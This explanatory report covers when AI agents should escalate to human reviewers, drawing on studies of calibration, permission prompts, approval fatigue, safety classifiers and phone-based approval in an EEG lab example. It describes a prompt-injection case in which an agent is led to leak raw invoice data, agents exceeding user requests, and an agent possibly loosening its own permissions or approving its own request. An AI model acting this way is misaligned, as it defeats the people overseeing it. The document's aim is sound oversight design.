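Reversible writes reduce the number of questions the agent should ask because they reduce L, the loss from a mistake. Suppose the agent wants to correct the header of recording 0137 and has a 1% chance of getting it wrong. If it overwrites the only copy, the expected loss is $1,000, so it should ask. If it corrects a working copy, the expected loss is $2, so it should go ahead without asking, because a question would cost $20.

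Grouping related decisions also helps. Asking about the 60 recordings from the older amplifier one by one would cost $1,200, but a single $20 question settles them all. A wrong guess would affect all 60 and cost $12,000, so the agent should ask if its chance of guessing wrong is above about 0.17%.

### Agents that misjudge their own accuracy

The formula needs a value for p, and an agent's own estimate is often wrong. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same threshold for a perfect reviewer and proves that a constant bias in the agent's estimates raises the expected cost, because the agent asks too rarely if it is overconfident and too often if it is underconfident.

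The researchers had eight models predict recorded human decisions, such as loan approvals and hotel cancellations, and then choose whether to act on each prediction or escalate. They inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. The average estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while actual accuracy was 75–80%. An EEG agent with a similar bias might estimate that 3% of its verdicts were wrong when the true figure was 20%. If an error cost $200 and a question cost $20, the agent would never ask, and each verdict would cost the lab an expected $40 instead of $20.

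On average, GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80%, close to the true 78%, but its estimates were up to 38 percentage points too low on loan decisions and up to 27 points too high on judging toxic comments. The models also differed in how much accuracy they required before acting. When the prompt stated the accuracy for each case, GPT-5-mini was equally likely to act or escalate at a stated accuracy of 53%, while GPT-5-nano reached that point at 91%. A lab that switches models could therefore get far more or far fewer questions with the same instructions.

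Stating the costs helped models that had time to reason. When a wrong action cost four times as much as a question, GPT-5-mini made the lower-cost choice in 64.7% of cases by default, and in 87.1% when it was given the cost ratio and reasoned for longer. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B to write out the cost calculation. It then chose correctly almost every time when the prompt supplied the accuracy, but only about 84% of the time when it didn't.

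A lab can estimate how often the agent is wrong by checking a sample of its work, without asking the agent how sure it is. If the check finds 2 wrong verdicts in 100 recordings of adults and 30 in 100 recordings of restless children, the lab can let the agent decide on the adults' recordings and send the children's to a person.

Twenty-nine correct decisions in a row are enough to show, at 95% confidence, that an agent's error rate is below a threshold of 10%. A threshold of 0.02% would take about 15,000. Few labs will ever have that many examples of an irreversible action, so most should require approval every time or forbid the action, however confident the agent is. The enforcement point has to apply this rule. In *Think Before You Act*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) propose that agents consult written rules before each consequential action and then proceed, change course or escalate,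 but they acknowledge that the same query can lead to different decisions in different runs.

For reversible work, the agent could ask a stronger model first, which would usually cost less than a person's time. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives a rule for when a weaker model should do this, based on its running estimate of how likely it is to succeed. In simulations, the method failed when those estimates were badly calibrated.

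The agent also has to ask about the right things. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) measures this using tasks with deliberate gaps that only a simulated colleague can fill. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that concern a real gap, and recall is the share of gaps that its questions resolve. Suppose an EEG task has three gaps and the agent asks ten questions. Four of the questions concern real gaps, and they resolve two of the three. Precision is then 40% and recall is 67%. The combined score, Ask-F1, is 2 × 0.40 × 0.67 / (0.40 + 0.67), or 50%. An agent can't score well by asking about everything or by never asking.

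### How PegasusAI Studio decides

In PegasusAI Studio, the agent acts under its user's identity. It must ask before every workflow submission, however confident it is and even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. It must also ask before writing outside the workflow and data directories, because such a write could change its own settings and loosen its permissions.

Thareja and colleagues describe three levels of autonomy, shown here with EEG examples:

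| Level | What the agent does | In the EEG run |
|---|---|---|
| Assist | Answers questions and proposes changes, which the user applies | Suggests a new test for dead electrodes |
| Approve (the default) | Makes changes and runs commands, but asks before submissions and outside writes | Edits the test, then asks before running it on the archive |
| Autopilot | Acts without confirmation | Edits, submits and resubmits overnight |

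The team hasn't moved any type of action to autopilot, although edits inside the two directories already need no confirmation. They want evidence that an agent can reliably resubmit repaired workflows before they let it do so unattended. Studio therefore records what happens after each failed run and prompts the user to report whether the assistant's suggestion fixed the problem. The team had no answers to evaluate when they described the system.

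Studio also warns the user when a step has run for at least ten minutes and at least five times its median duration. The median comes from successful runs of the same step in the current workflow run and the previous five. A step that normally takes 30 seconds triggers the warning after ten minutes, while one that takes three hours triggers it only after 15 hours. The team added the warning after a step that usually took seconds occupied a machine for 40 minutes while the page showed no failure. The warning lets a person step in even if the agent hasn't noticed a problem.

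In one case study, a workflow for the black hole images failed twice. An agent found that three of its four software containers were missing, rebuilt them with the user's approval and resubmitted the workflow. All 55 jobs then succeeded, less than an hour after the first failure. In another case study, the agent found three faults in an old weather-radar workflow, which then completed all 86 jobs.

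These studies are observational. The team chose the cases, most users were developers or collaborators, and nobody ran the same work without approvals for comparison. The studies show that an agent can finish real work while asking permission, but not whether the approvals prevented any mistakes.

### What a good request contains

Most permission prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). This can hide what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of file damage by agents and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 of these, the prompt was uninformative. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

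A request about the older amplifier could read:

```
Action:        label the electrodes in 60 recordings with layout B,
               in the draft results only
Evidence:      layout B fits the signals in 41 recordings,
               layout A in 12, and neither in 7
Alternatives:  use layout A, or leave all 60 unresolved
Consequences:  a wrong layout could spoil 60 verdicts;
               you can undo the change from the saved version
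No answer by
18:00:         the 60 stay unresolved, and the agent continues
               with the other 3,940
```

The last entry is the safe default, so silence never counts as approval. The line about undoing the change follows a suggestion in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) that prompts should show how recoverable an action is. The host should fill in the action from the tool call, because the agent's description could be wrong or shaped by an injected instruction.

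*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the content of an approval request matters. In the main example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. An injected instruction makes the agent copy raw invoice rows into a report, and the agent then asks to send that report to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look acceptable, so the reviewer can't see the problem without knowing where the report's contents came from.

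Each of 80 volunteers used one of four interfaces to judge 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact tool arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
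| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The benefit of organising it around the consequence is less certain. The adjusted estimate was 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals, but the plausible range ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. With each of the last two interfaces, reviewers approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on a chain of steps.

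Better-informed reviewers also refused more legitimate requests, up to 14.2%. If each wrongful refusal costs the lab $50, that adds as much as $7 to the cost of a question.

The volunteers were shown correct summaries, but a real system has to produce them. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitoring software detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When the software blocked flagged actions instead of informing a reviewer, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. If software can recognise a violation this well, the lab may not need to ask anyone about it.

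### Approval on a separate device

During a long run, the researcher may be asleep or away from the computer when the agent has a question. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a report for the OpenID Foundation, recommends a standard called Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA). The agent's software sends a request to an authorization server, which notifies the researcher's phone. The researcher approves or refuses on the phone, and the agent can work on other recordings while it waits. Using a separate device also makes it harder for an agent that controls the researcher's browser to approve its own request.

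Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) can return the person's decision to the agent in three ways. In poll mode, the agent checks for an answer at regular intervals. In ping mode, the server notifies the agent when an answer is ready to collect, and in push mode, the server sends the answer directly. If the agent asks at 02:00 and the researcher answers at 08:00, polling every five minutes takes 72 checks. CIBA also allows a "binding message" that describes the requested action. Phone screens are small, so the message should link to the full request.

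An approval can be out of date by the time it arrives. Suppose the agent asks at 02:00 to publish a new summary table, a colleague corrects 12 entries in the current one at 07:00, and the researcher approves the request at 08:00. The host should compare both tables with the versions in the request and ask the researcher again if either has changed. If neither has, the approval should produce a short-lived token for that one action.

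Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, object that human consent through CIBA can't keep up with autonomous agents. If each of the 125 EEG batches raised one question that took 20 minutes to answer, the researcher would need about 42 hours to answer them all. South also warns of this overload and suggests allowing routine actions automatically and sending only unusual ones to the user's phone.

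### How often do reviewers catch errors?

Approval fatigue sets in when people see so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Most of these requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

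Stronger evidence comes from a controlled test in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused only six that the classifier would have allowed, so using both would have stopped 89.6%.

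Anthropic used these results to justify replacing prompts with its own classifier. The testers also had less at stake than developers working on their own projects. Among real sessions that a safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. But users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, and a model judged the harm, so factors other than the mode may explain part of the gap.

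*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people are better protected when they set rules in advance. The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group decided whether to approve each action, another relied on a model, and the third wrote a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as deleting something or spending money. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9. But the group that wrote them blocked a smaller share of the excessive actions, 20.1 percentage points below the group that reviewed each action and 14.5 points below the group that relied on the model.

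The participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came up during the run. Users approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group. Yan compared whole designs and can't say which feature made the rules less effective.

The studies differ greatly in how many bad requests reviewers caught:

| Study | Share of bad requests | Bad requests stopped |
|---|---|---|
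| Hossain and colleagues, consequence summary | 50% | 75.8% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 50% | 45.0% |
| Yan, rules set in advance | 39% | About 40% |
| Anthropic, permission prompts | One per session | 13.6% |

People may be more alert when bad requests are common. If so, the first three rows overstate how well a researcher would do after approving a hundred harmless requests. The tasks and participants also differed, so the table can't show how much of the gap is due to frequency.

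The threshold depends heavily on the catch rate. With a $20 question and a $200 error, asking a reviewer who catches 13.6% of errors is worthwhile only when p exceeds 74%. At a catch rate of 5%, asking costs more than it saves at any p. A quick click might cost only 50 cents, but frequent prompts may make the reviewer less careful when an important one appears. Suppose a session includes one action with a 1% chance of causing a $100,000 loss. If 50 earlier prompts reduce the catch rate from 17% to 5%, the expected loss rises by $120, while the clicks cost only $25.

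### Fewer prompts or more?

People who get too many prompts often turn them off. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. In 80 of the file-damage reports, the agent's actions were approved automatically. Software professionals interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure.

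A lab can remove many permission prompts without giving the agent more authority. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites Anthropic's report that running commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits the damage they can do, reduced Claude Code's prompts by 84%. But a sandbox takes work to set up, and each new capability needs configuring, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that the only alternative to frequent prompts in commercial agents is often an automated reviewer that users have little or no control over.

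There is also a case for asking more often. Anthropic's classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the test. If an agent attempted ten such commands and the misses were independent, at least one would get through 69% of the time. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. A classifier is also designed to catch dangerous actions, so it would probably allow a harmless-looking command that applied the wrong electrode layout to 60 recordings.

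People seem to engage more when a request involves a real choice. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, although they may reject some plans out of preference rather than because the plan is wrong. In Brain Researcher's schizophrenia study, a reviewer found the reversed prediction by reading the code and results. A yes-or-no prompt would not have revealed it.

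The evidence therefore favours fewer routine permission prompts and more questions that need a person's knowledge. For the EEG run, the lab could use these rules:

| Action | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read a recording or write a draft result | Allow | Drafts are easy to replace |
| Choose a layout for the 60 older recordings | Ask once | One answer settles all 60 |
| Publish a table that changes more than 100 verdicts | Ask, and show the changes | Colleagues may use it before anyone finds a mistake |
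| Send a report outside the university | Ask, and show where its contents came from | Nobody can recall it |
| Change or delete a raw recording | Refuse | A tired reviewer might approve it |

These rules might produce three or four questions in a run of 12,000 tool calls. The lab can also measure its catch rate by occasionally inserting a harmless test request that the reviewer should refuse. If a reviewer refuses 8 of 20 test requests over several months, q is about 40%, and the threshold for asking about a $200 error rises from 10% to 25%.
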